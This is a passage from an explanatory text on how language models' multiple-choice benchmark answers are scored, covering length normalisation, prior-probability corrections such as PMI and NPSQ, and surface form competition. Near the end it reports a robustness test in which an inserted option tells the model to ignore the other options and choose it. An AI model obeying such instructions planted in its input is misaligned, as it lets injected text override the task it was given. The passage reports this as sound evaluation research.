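The two sentences in a BLiMP pair are almost the same length. Question-answering benchmarks seldom match their options so closely, and one option may be a single word while another is a whole clause. Length then affects the scores regardless of the model's knowledge, which violates the assumption that they differ only because of the property tested. Researchers call this length bias.

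### Why the sum favours short options

The cost of extra tokens mounts quickly. Five extra tokens with a probability of 0.3 each make an option about 400 times less probable.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows the result on Yahoo texts that belong to ten equally frequent topics. Llama 3.1 8B had to pick each text's topic without seeing any solved examples. "Health" and "Sports" are the only topic names that consist of a single token, and under the plain sum the model chose them far too often.

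The preference for short options is not always an error. EleutherAI's note on normalisation points out that the plain sum corresponds to the chance that a text sampled from the model would contain the option. This is the right quantity for a tester who wants to know what the model is likely to write, and a particular long text is less likely than a particular short one. A longer answer also tends to claim more, so it can be wrong in more ways. In the extreme case, one option is the beginning of another, and the shorter one can never score lower. For example, "an ice cube" can't score below "an ice cube in a glass", because every text that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one.

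The effect of answer length on the score is an error when the tester wants to know which answer the model identifies as correct and the answers differ in length only because of how they are worded. If a geography question offers "Chad" and "the Democratic Republic of the Congo", for example, the length of each name has no bearing on which country is correct.

### Dividing by tokens, characters or bytes

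The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides each answer's log-likelihood by its length. Measuring length in tokens, characters or bytes can change which answer scores highest. Suppose option A has 2 tokens, 14 characters and a log-likelihood of −5, while option B has 5 tokens, 20 characters and a log-likelihood of −8. Option B scores higher per token (−1.6 against −2.5), but option A scores higher per character (about −0.36 against −0.40).

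| Score | Option A | Option B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 | −8 | A |
| Divided by tokens | −2.5 | −1.6 | B |
| Divided by characters | −0.357 | −0.400 | A |

B's log-likelihood is 1.6 times as far below zero as A's, so dividing by length favours B only if B is more than 1.6 times as long as A. B has 2.5 times as many tokens but only 1.43 times as many characters, so dividing by tokens favours B and dividing by characters favours A. Dividing by bytes gives the same result as dividing by characters if both options are in plain English, where each letter takes one byte. The two counts differ in other languages because in UTF-8, the most common encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three.

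Another drawback of token counts is that they depend on the tokeniser. A second model could give A and B the same log-likelihoods but split A into four tokens. A's score would then be −1.25, which beats B's −1.6, so this model would answer A. One of the two models therefore gets the item wrong, although both assign the same probabilities. Such differences in token counts are common. The topic names in one dataset that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use average 2.75 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 3.10 for Mistral 7B.

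For this reason EleutherAI's harness does not report scores divided by tokens, although the GPT-3 paper used such scores for most of its tasks. The harness reports accuracy under the plain sum as "acc" and accuracy after division by bytes as "acc_norm". Papers sometimes confuse the two kinds of division. For example, *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) used the harness for its tests but describes acc_norm as division by tokens.

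How much the rule matters depends on the benchmark. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the correct answers from each benchmark's training items and scored each model in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version. PIQA asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task, SciQ contains science questions, and WinoGrande asks which of two names fits a gap in a sentence.

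| Benchmark | Sum | Divided by tokens | Divided by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.7% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| ARC, harder part | 64.6% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| PIQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| SciQ | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| WinoGrande | 72.8% | 72.2% | not tested |

Dividing by characters adds 18.5 points on HellaSwag but hardly matters on PIQA and WinoGrande, probably because the competing texts are nearly the same length. No rule is best in every case, even within one benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, dividing by characters scores slightly higher than dividing by tokens for this model, but for the version with 0.6 billion parameters, dividing by tokens scores higher, by 44.2 to 42.8 per cent.

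Dividing by answer length can raise a model's score without measuring its knowledge better. HellaSwag's correct endings come from existing texts, while a language model generated the wrong ones. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What the HellaSwag?* that the generated endings can be shorter. If so, any scoring rule that favours long options would raise the score whether or not the model understood the scene.

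### Leaked probability and over-correction

One explanation for why division helps is that some probability goes to other continuations at every token. In the earlier example, the model gave "cube" a probability of 0.5 after "an ice", and the other half went to words such as "cream". Even when a model strongly favors one answer, it gives some probability at each token to other wordings, spellings and punctuation. If that share were the same at every token, the log-likelihood would fall in proportion to the number of tokens, and division would cancel the effect.

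The average log-likelihood per token should then be about the same for short and long options, but Chizhov and colleagues found that on HellaSwag it rises with length, especially for items based on video captions. The different origins of correct and wrong endings may partly explain this, but they also suggest that the start of any text is hard to predict and that later tokens get easier as the context grows. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe the same effect in labels, where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

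A better description therefore has a fixed part as well as a part that grows with length:

log P(a | x) = q − cn

Here n is the number of tokens, c is the loss per token, and q is a negative number for the cost of starting on this answer at all. Dividing by n gives q/n − c. The loss per token is now the same for every option and no longer affects the ranking, but the fixed cost is spread over more tokens in a long option than in a short one. Take two options that are equally good, with q = −4 and c = 1 for both:

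| Option | Tokens | Sum | Divided by tokens | Sum plus 1 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| Long | 8 | −12 | −1.5 | −4 |

Summing the log-probabilities favours the short option, and dividing that sum by the option's length favours the long one. Only adding back the loss for each token gives the correct result, which is a tie.

Oostermeijer (2026) reports in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing by length often over-corrects, replacing a bias towards short answers with one towards long answers, and that the bias of each scoring rule depends on how the lengths of the options are distributed. In the formula that Tjuatja and colleagues fitted to single sentences, the constant γ partly offsets a bias towards long sentences, because dividing γ by length raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones.

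Oostermeijer proposes a replacement called Bayesian accuracy, which combines an explicit prior over length (how probable answers of each length are before the model scores them) with the model's probabilities to get a posterior probability for each option. This removes linear length effects, which grow in proportion to length, as cn does above. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and it showed less length bias than either the sum or division across several benchmarks and numbers of in-context examples. That makes it an attractive default, but less length bias does not guarantee a better measure of knowledge, because a length-neutral rule can still favour familiar phrases.

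The loss per token also differs between options, and no formula based on length alone can account for this. *LBR* (2026) studies language models that recommend items by scoring their titles. It finds that longer titles often contain a larger share of easily predicted tokens, so dividing by length biases the recommendations towards them. A common compromise is to divide by the length raised to a power α, where α = 0 leaves the sum unchanged and α = 1 is full division. Even values of α close to zero could make the recommendations less accurate.

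Cho and colleagues exploited both biases by replacing one wrong option in each item with a text unrelated to the question, then testing Llama 3.1 8B in the cloze format. When the replacement was "Hello, everyone.", it had the highest plain sum in 93 per cent of HellaSwag items, and accuracy fell by 54 points. When it was a three-sentence welcome to a project meeting, it had the highest normalised score in 41 per cent of the items in the harder part of ARC, and accuracy fell by 18 points. The short greeting has a high sum because it contains few tokens, all of them common. The long one scores well after division because nearly every word is easy to predict from the words before it.

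### Length as a stand-in for prior probability

A different explanation is that length is a rough substitute for an option's prior probability, the probability the model gives to its text without the question. Long texts generally have low prior probabilities, so dividing by length helps options that were improbable from the start. The resulting scores may better reflect how the question affects each option's probability.

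Cho and colleagues proposed a score that shows exactly how dividing by length relates to correcting for prior probability. The score is (L − L₀) / (−L₀), where L is an option's log-likelihood after the question and L₀ is its log-likelihood without the question. This is the rise due to the question as a share of the largest possible rise, and it simplifies to 1 − L/L₀. If L₀ were exactly proportional to length, the score would rank the options in the same order as dividing L by length. Dividing by length is therefore in effect a correction for prior probability that assumes every token is equally improbable in advance. This assumption is crude because five words of a stock phrase and five rare mineral names have very different prior probabilities.

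If length were a good substitute for how likely an option is without the question, dividing by it should make the model's choices depend less on the options and more on the question. Cho and colleagues tested this by splitting the score gap between the two highest-scoring options into the part already present without the question and the part the question adds. In the cloze format, the options alone contributed the larger part in 50 to 60 per cent of items. Length normalisation did not reliably lower this share, and on the harder part of ARC it sometimes raised it.

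Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU in the cloze format show where the extra points came from:

| | Sum | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, mainly because of the question | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| Correct, mainly because of the options | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Total correct | 44.6% | 46.8% |

The entire gain of about two points came from items where the model's choice depended mostly on the options themselves, so normalisation raised the score here without revealing more understanding of the questions.

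A more direct test is to correct for the prior probability itself and see whether length still matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared four rules on three benchmarks in the cloze format. One of the rules divides an option's probability by its prior probability, which in logarithms amounts to the PMI correction (short for pointwise mutual information). These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, measured as macro-F1, a relative of accuracy that gives every label equal weight:

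| Scoring rule | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.1 | 61.6 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Length only | 37.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Prior probability only | 36.5 | 37.2 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Length and prior probability | 44.4 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 58.8 |

If length were only a substitute for prior probability, correcting for prior probability should work at least as well as dividing by length, and doing both should add nothing. On OpenBookQA, the two corrections perform almost equally well when used alone. On the other benchmarks, correcting only for prior probability is much worse than no correction, and the combination is best on all three. The order is the same on average for the four other models in the study.

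Used alone, the prior correction fails because short options have high prior probabilities, so it penalises them heavily. The corrected score is also still a sum over tokens, so small gains at each token of a long option add up. The failure may also be partly due to poor estimates of the prior probabilities, which the study measured with a handful of meaningless inputs such as "N/A". These results suggest that length and prior probability are overlapping but separate sources of error, and that correcting for one can increase the error from the other.

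### Normalised contextual calibration

The combined rule in the last row of the table is called normalised contextual calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense designed it for classification, where a model assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Earlier methods of correcting for prior probability mostly assumed one-token labels or looked only at a label's first token, and the first token alone can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative".

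The method first takes the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it ranks labels in the same order as dividing each label's log-probability by its number of tokens. The method then divides the result by a baseline, which is the same quantity computed with the text to be classified replaced by a content-free input. The baseline is averaged over five such inputs, including an empty string, a single space and "Lorem ipsum".

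Here is how it might classify a text about vaccines. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Health | Business & Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| Geometric mean | 0.15 | 0.258 |
| Baseline | 0.05 | 0.295 |
| Geometric mean divided by baseline | 3.0 | 0.87 |

The geometric mean alone would put the text under "Business & Finance", because the last two of that label's three tokens are nearly certain after the first. They are just as certain without the text, so the baseline removes the advantage. In the study's Yahoo test, dividing by the number of tokens spread the model's choices more evenly over short and long labels, but it also made the model choose "Business & Finance" far too often.

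The method's average macro-F1 over eight classification datasets, with five solved examples in the prompt, was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than that of the next best rule, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 63.5, compared with 54.2 for plain probabilities and 54.7 for dividing by the number of tokens. The gains were largest on datasets with many labels or long labels. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, the score rose from 41.0 to 67.7.

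The method can also lower scores. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories, the same model's score fell from 83.8 to 78.0, and its score also fell on a set of film reviews with five ratings. Five examples are enough to show the model every label in these two datasets. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the examples had already made the correction unnecessary, so further adjustment only distorted the result. In question answering, each item has its own options, so earlier items cannot reveal them. The gains there were smaller, but every model improved on average, though not on every benchmark. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, scored 60.5 on CommonsenseQA after division by tokens and 57.7 with the full method.

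### Length when only the letters are scored

The letter format removes the penalty on long options, and dividing by the length of a one-token label changes nothing. The length of the options can still affect the answer because the options appear in the prompt.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o rewrite options at greater length without adding any hint of the answer. "Paris", for example, became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then lengthened either the correct option or one wrong option and left the other three alone. On MMLU, accuracy changed as follows:

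| Model | Original options | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

Every model chose the longer option more often. The effect was largest for the smallest model and weaker on the harder part of ARC, where GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 95.5 and 97.1 per cent. The effect also grew with length, at least for correct options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0 per cent when the correct option had at most ten words, 75.3 per cent with ten to twenty and 84.0 per cent with more than twenty. A manual check of 100 rewritten MMLU items found a problem in only one, so accidental hints are unlikely to explain changes of this size.

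Whether length itself drives the models' choices is less clear. A single long option among three short ones stands out, and in exams written by people it may well be correct, because the exam writer took care to make it precise. Zhao and colleagues also found that models tended to pick the correct option when all three wrong ones were longer, as would happen if the models picked whichever option differed from the rest.

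Questions about pictures give a different result. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could choose the right description of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish. On the bird pictures, with the species names left out, GPT-4o was right 62.8 per cent of the time when all four descriptions were short. Its accuracy dropped to 45.2 per cent when only the correct description was short, although that made the correct option stand out, and rose to 92.8 per cent when only the correct one was long. A long description gives the model more features to compare with the picture, but this cannot explain why it chose wrong descriptions more often when they were long.

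Answer length affected the models more when they had less information. Adding the species names to the descriptions reduced the effect, and blurring the pictures increased it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blurring widened the gap between long and short correct answers from 67 to 72 points. The researchers also measured the probabilities of the answer letters at successive layers of the network. The early layers showed no preference for long wrong options, and a steady preference emerged around the fourteenth layer. The bias therefore arises while the model processes the options, not from the scoring rule.

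Corrections to the final score can then do little more than shift the errors from one kind of item to another. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried several on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with these results on the bird pictures without species names:

| Correction | Only the correct option is short | Only the correct option is long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| PMI correction | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| Full division by length | 41.9% | 85.8% |
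| Preferring the early layers' answer | 45.5% | 24.7% |

Each correction helps when the correct answer is short and hurts when it is long. The average over the two columns rises by 0.5 points with the PMI correction and by 3.9 with division. It is puzzling that division helps short answers, because dividing a negative log-probability by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which should favour long options. The study may have divided positive scores instead.

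The rule in the last row switches from the final answer to the one favoured by the early layers when the two differ in length. It cannot distinguish a long wrong option from a long right one. A refined version improved accuracy in both columns, to 48.4 and 95.0 per cent, but only because the researchers specified in advance whether the correct answer was the short one or the long one.

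## How probable an option is before the question is read

Two options of the same length can still have very different probabilities before the model sees the question. Common words and stock phrases are probable after almost any text, so an option made of them scores well whatever the question is. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which language models answered survey questions by ranking a fixed set of replies. On many questions the models gave "very important" much more probability than the other replies, and in some cases they gave almost none to replies containing the word "rather". The subject of the question made little difference.

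A model that is given all the options and answers with a letter can also favour familiar answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and correct answers fixed and changed only the wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7 per cent when all three wrong options had more Wikipedia page views than the correct one, and 65.1 per cent when the wrong options were chosen at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 62.8 to 55.4 per cent. Llama-3-8B's score hardly changed (44.9 and 45.5 per cent), possibly because a world-famous name with no link to the question is easy to rule out.

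### Separating the question's part of the score

With P(a) for an option's prior probability, any log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log P(a | x) = log P(a) + [log P(a | x) − log P(a)]

The first term is the option's score without the question, and the bracketed term is what the question adds. A fair multiple-choice test would give every option the same prior, but nothing in a model's training makes the priors equal. When they differ, the option with the highest total may be one the question did little to support.

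The PMI correction ranks the options by the part in brackets alone:

PMI(a, x) = log P(a | x) − log P(a)

A value of 0 means that the question doesn't change the option's probability, and a value of 2.3 means that it makes the option ten times as probable. By Bayes' rule, the value also equals log P(x | a) − log P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every option, the correction in theory ranks the options by how probable each one makes the question. A tester who considers all the options equally likely in advance should want this ranking.

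OpenAI used a similar score for three of the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper before Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed the correction as a general method in *Surface Form Competition*. They wanted to address surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer split the probability among them, but the correction removes differences in prior probability whatever their cause.

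### Measuring the prior after "because"

P(a) is hard to measure directly. Models like GPT-3 do not learn to estimate the probability of a text fragment that comes from nowhere, and Holtzman and colleagues found that their estimates "vary wildly". They therefore measure the prior after a short prompt that shows what kind of text should follow but contains nothing specific to the item. This version is called domain-conditional PMI:

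PMI_DC(a, x) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | domain prompt)

Their main example comes from COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects. The prompt is "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The second is the better answer, since bars usually close at a fixed hour, but GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability. The domain prompt here is the single word "because", so an option's probability after it measures how likely that option is as a cause of anything at all. In the table, −16 is roughly GPT-3's actual log-likelihood, and the other log-likelihoods are invented.

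| Option | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | −14 | −15 | 1 |
| it was 3 AM | −16 | −20 | 4 |

Crowds explain many things, so "it was crowded" is a fairly probable cause before the model reads about the bar, and reading about the bar raises its probability only a little. The time of night explains fewer things, but its probability rises much more when the model reads about a bar closing. GPT-3's actual probabilities led to the same reversal.

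Each benchmark needs its own domain prompt, which is usually the end of the normal prompt. Holtzman and colleagues use "The story continues:" for StoryCloze and "the answer is:" for ARC. The correction requires scoring each option one more time.

### Why different rules won on different benchmarks

The table shows results for the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, tested with no solved examples in the prompt. The model is long out of date, but few later studies compare the rules on so many benchmarks. The "prior alone" column shows how often the option with the highest prior was correct.

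| Benchmark | Guessing | Prior alone | Sum | Divided by tokens | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC, easier part | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| ARC, harder part | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

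The prior column largely explains which benchmarks benefit from the correction. On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest prior is correct less than half as often as a random guess. The prior misleads the model there, and removing it adds almost 25 points. On HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC, the prior does much better than guessing, so the correction removes useful information and the score falls. On StoryCloze, the prior does about as well as guessing, but it still adds noise to the comparison, which may be why removing it gains almost five points.

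Holtzman and colleagues looked for the reasons in the test items. Many of HellaSwag's machine-written wrong endings are on topic but strange in themselves, so the start of the scene isn't needed to tell whether they make sense. A search engine or a count of word co-occurrences can answer the easier ARC questions. Their correct options include stock phrases such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air", which are probable even without the question.

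Across all 16 test sets in the study, domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5 per cent with the largest GPT-3 and on 86.7 per cent with the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But the wording of the prompt can matter more than the correction. On SST-2, where the model judges whether film reviews are positive, the largest model averaged 72.5 per cent with the sum and 74.8 per cent with PMI over 15 prompts. The standard deviation between prompts was 15.7 points for the sum and 14.0 for PMI.

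The same split between benchmarks appears with later models. In tests of 15 base models with five solved examples, Gu and colleagues found that PMI gave the highest cloze score for every model on OpenBookQA and for none on HellaSwag or the easier part of ARC. Their standard therefore uses PMI for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC, whose correct answers often use unexpected words. For HellaSwag, the easier part of ARC and MMLU, it uses dividing by the number of characters. PMI was best for eight of the 15 models on MMLU, but it takes more computation. *Dual-objective Language Models* follows the same split and measures the prior after "Answer:".

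Choosing the rule that gives the best score on each benchmark is practical, but it treats the prior inconsistently. The standard removes the prior on OpenBookQA, where it favors wrong answers, and leaves it partly in place on HellaSwag, where it favors correct ones. Both choices raise the score, so two percentages in the same table may measure different things, even for the two halves of ARC.

### Subtracting only part of the prior

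The full correction can make the model favor improbable options instead of probable ones. *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, 2022) showed this with the largest GPT-2 by separating items whose correct option has the highest prior from those whose correct option has the lowest. The last three columns give the model's accuracy on these items.

| Benchmark and prior of the correct option | Items | Sum | Full correction | Partial correction |
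|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier part: highest | 183 of 570 | 83.1% | 36.6% | 55.7% |
| ARC, easier part: lowest | 109 of 570 | 23.9% | 73.4% | 54.1% |
| ARC, harder part: highest | 64 of 299 | 68.8% | 18.8% | 39.1% |
| ARC, harder part: lowest | 86 of 299 | 4.7% | 48.8% | 31.4% |

With the sum, the model rarely picks the correct answer when that answer has a low prior. With the full correction, it does worst when the correct answer has a high prior, and on the harder questions it picks these answers less often than a random guesser would. The correction still raises the total score on the harder ARC questions, but lowers it on the easier ones, because the correct option has the highest prior in only 21 per cent of the harder items, compared with 32 per cent of the easier ones.

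The reversal happens partly because improbable options have more room to rise. A log-likelihood cannot exceed 0, so an option with a prior log-likelihood of −3 can gain at most 3, while one at −16 can gain up to 16. A question about rocks makes every mineral name much more probable, including the wrong ones, and the rarest names may gain the most.

Kumar therefore subtracts only a fraction g of the prior:

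score = log P(a | x) − g log P(a)

The fraction depends on how much the question changes the model's predictions. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i as the first token after the question and qᵢ its probability after a neutral prompt. The version in the table uses

g = √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … over the whole vocabulary

If the two sets of predictions are identical, g is 1 and the score subtracts the full prior. If they share no tokens, g is 0 and the score is the plain sum. The idea is that a model depends less on its prior preferences when it gets a lot of information from the question.

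On the easier part of ARC, partial correction makes the model almost equally good at finding probable and improbable answers, but its total accuracy is 56.5 per cent, below the plain sum's 58.3 per cent. Kumar argues that the sum's accuracy is the less reliable figure, because a preference for probable options raises scores on this benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, the partial correction scores 49.7 per cent, against 47.9 for the full correction and 37.2 for the sum. The formula for g is only a heuristic. It is based on the first token of the answer and applies the same fraction to every option.

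### Choice sensitivity

A benchmark score does not show how many of the model's choices depend on priors. Cho and colleagues measure this with what they call choice sensitivity, which builds on their split of the score gap between the two highest-scoring options, a₁ and a₂:

Δchoice = S(a₁ without the question) − S(a₂ without the question)

Δquestion = [S(a₁) − S(a₂)] − Δchoice

Here S is whatever score the tester uses. An item is choice sensitive if Δchoice is larger than Δquestion, and choice sensitivity is the share of such items. Suppose option B has a log-likelihood of −4 and a prior of −8, while option A has −10 and −16. Under the plain sum, B wins by 6 with the question and would have won by 8 without it. Δchoice is therefore 8, and Δquestion is −2 because the question narrowed B's lead by 2. Since 8 is larger than −2, the item is choice sensitive.

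Choice sensitivity was about 0.2 to 0.4 in the letter and hybrid formats, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 in the cloze format. In the cloze format it fell as models grew, and instruction-tuned models almost always had lower values than their base models. Adding solved examples did not lower choice sensitivity, and tended to raise it in the letter and hybrid formats.

A choice-sensitive answer is not necessarily wrong or uninformed. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the results under the plain sum were as follows:

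| Format | Items decided mainly by the question | Share of these correct | Items decided mainly by the options | Share of these correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 48.0% | 59% | 52.0% | 32% |
| Letter | 76.4% | 70% | 23.6% | 60% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 64% | 24.4% | 54% |

In the letter and hybrid formats, the prompt still lists all the options when the question is removed, so the model can compare them. Its option-driven choices are right more than half the time, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Some of that success may come from the question, which can support the same choice less strongly than the options do. But the figures are inconsistent with the options contributing only bias. In the cloze format, where the model sees one option at a time, option-driven choices are right only slightly more often than guesses.

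### NPSQ, a correction relative to the possible gain

Cho and colleagues' own score, the gain due to the question as a share of the largest possible gain, is called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

NPSQ(a, x) = [log P(a | x) − log P(a)] / [−log P(a)]

The numerator is the PMI correction. An option scores 1 if the question raises its probability to 1, 0 if the question leaves its probability unchanged, and less than 0 if the question lowers it.

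Applied to options A and B, the two corrections disagree:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood after the question | −10 | −4 |
| Log of the prior probability | −16 | −8 |
| PMI | 6 | 4 |
| NPSQ | 6/16 = 0.375 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

PMI picks A, because the question makes A about 400 times as probable and B only about 55 times. NPSQ picks B, because B's gain is half of its maximum possible gain, while A's is only three eighths. Kumar's rule scores A at −10 + 16g and B at −4 + 8g, so it picks A only if g is above 0.75.

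These numbers alone cannot show which answer the model "knows". PMI has the clearer justification, since it follows from Bayes' rule if all the options deserve equal priors. But this requires accurate estimates of both probabilities, and Kumar's results show that full subtraction can favour improbable options too much. NPSQ limits this advantage but has no comparable derivation, and it can give a high score for very little evidence. An option whose probability rises from 0.37 to 0.67 has an NPSQ of about 0.6, while one whose log probability rises from −16 to −8, making it almost 3,000 times as probable, has an NPSQ of only 0.5.

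Scoring rules often disagree in practice. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which subtracts each option's log-probability after a neutral prompt, reports that three scoring rules chose the same option only 58.0 and 63.4 per cent of the time.

### Inserting an option that has nothing to do with the question

Cho and colleagues also used NPSQ to score the items in which irrelevant text replaces a wrong option. In one example, a man takes a loaf of bread out of the oven, and the correct continuation has him slice it and serve it warm. The inserted option is "Hello, everyone.", the greeting that received 93 per cent of predictions on HellaSwag under the plain sum. With NPSQ, fewer than 0.17 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions moved to this greeting or to the longer welcome message that had caused errors under length normalisation. Accuracy changed by less than 0.05 points.

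The inserted option had different text in the other formats. In the letter format, it told the model to ignore the other options and gave its own letter as the best answer. In the hybrid format, it said that it fit the question best. The table gives the results on MMLU.

| Format and score | Predictions that moved to the inserted option | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, plain sum | 27.5% | −11.5 points |
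| Letter, NPSQ | 10.1% | not stated |
| Hybrid, plain sum | 24.7% | −8.6 points |
| Hybrid, length-normalised | 38.8% | −17.2 points |
| Hybrid, NPSQ | 5.7% | +3.3 points |

NPSQ is less stable here because the prompt lists all the options, so changing one changes the scores of the others. With Mistral 7B, NPSQ's accuracy fell noticeably in both formats. The inserted texts also test whether the model follows an instruction hidden in an option, which has little to do with how common the words are.

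The greeting test is convincing evidence against the plain sum but much weaker evidence for NPSQ. Without the question, P(a | x) equals P(a), so every option has an NPSQ of 0 and choice sensitivity has nothing to measure. A greeting that the question does not make more probable also scores about 0 or less by definition, whether or not the model understands the question. PMI has the same property, but Cho and colleagues compared NPSQ only with the sum and the length-normalised score. The test therefore supports some correction for the prior but doesn't show that NPSQ corrects for it better than PMI. It also doesn't show how well NPSQ separates a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, because the question makes both more probable.

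### Unstable priors

All these corrections depend on an estimate of the prior, which small changes to the neutral prompt or the model can alter. Holtzman and colleagues' results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, provide a simple example. Ranking by the prior alone gives the same answer to every question. This scored 62.2 per cent for the GPT-3 versions with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters and 37.8 per cent for those with 6.7 and 175 billion. The two figures add up to 100, so the preferred word switched back and forth as the models grew. Gu and colleagues leave BoolQ scores uncorrected because they think a model should be able to produce words as common as "yes" and "no" without help, especially after seeing both in the solved examples.

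Different estimates of the prior may also explain conflicting results on CommonsenseQA. Correcting for the prior raised GPT-3's accuracy in Holtzman and colleagues' study but sharply lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's comparison. The studies used different models and measures, but they also estimated the prior with different neutral prompts. Holtzman and colleagues used "the answer is:", which leads naturally to an answer, while the later study averaged over inputs such as "N/A", which hardly ever come before an answer in ordinary text.

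The correction can also make a score less useful for following a model's training. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of test set-ups that differed only in the scoring rule. For models with 2 billion parameters, PMI did better in 66 per cent of comparisons on how clearly the scores stood out from chance, but in only 18 per cent on how steadily they rose with training. For larger models, PMI did better on the first measure in only 17 per cent of comparisons, though this result is only suggestive because it comes from three models. The prior also changes during training, so a PMI score can fall because an option became more probable in general, even if its probability after the question did not fall.

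### Knowledge in the prior

Even with a perfect estimate of the prior, it would be unclear whether to subtract it. "Ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air" is a true statement, and a model may give it a high prior partly because it has learned how clouds form. Replacing "evaporates" with "freezes" would make the text less probable before the model reads any question, and the difference would reflect knowledge as well as word frequency. Subtracting the prior removes the effects of both. On the easier part of ARC, where PMI lowered GPT-3's score by ten points, some of the loss may come from removing knowledge that the questions were meant to test.

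A model that sees all the options can try to infer the question from them. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models the options without the question and read the reasoning they wrote. In some cases the models tried to work out the missing question, which takes knowledge of the subject. The paper concludes that success without the question is not always a flaw. A corrected score gives no credit for this inference, while an uncorrected score credits it the same as a preference for stock phrases.

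## When one answer has several wordings

Holtzman and colleagues proposed the PMI correction because a model can favor a correct answer that is worded differently from the test's option. They use the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person who reads the list picks the whirlpool bath. In the cloze format, the list isn't in the prompt, and "a bathtub" is a more natural continuation. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher, an effect called surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

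### Why a split can cost the item

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that models divide an answer's probability among its wordings, which is almost certainly true of any model that can phrase an answer in more than one way. The second is that this makes models look worse than they are. Whether it does depends on which options lose the most probability.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put the hypothesis into symbols. For an option a, let G(a) be the set of all texts that express the same answer, including a itself. The competition on an item is the probability that these sets hold beyond the listed wordings, added up over the options:

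[P(G(a₁) | x) − P(a₁ | x)] + [P(G(a₂) | x) − P(a₂ | x)] + …

A ranking free of competition would compare the totals P(G(a) | x). If s(a) is the listed wording's share of its total, the score that testers actually compute is

log P(a | x) = log P(G(a) | x) + log s(a)

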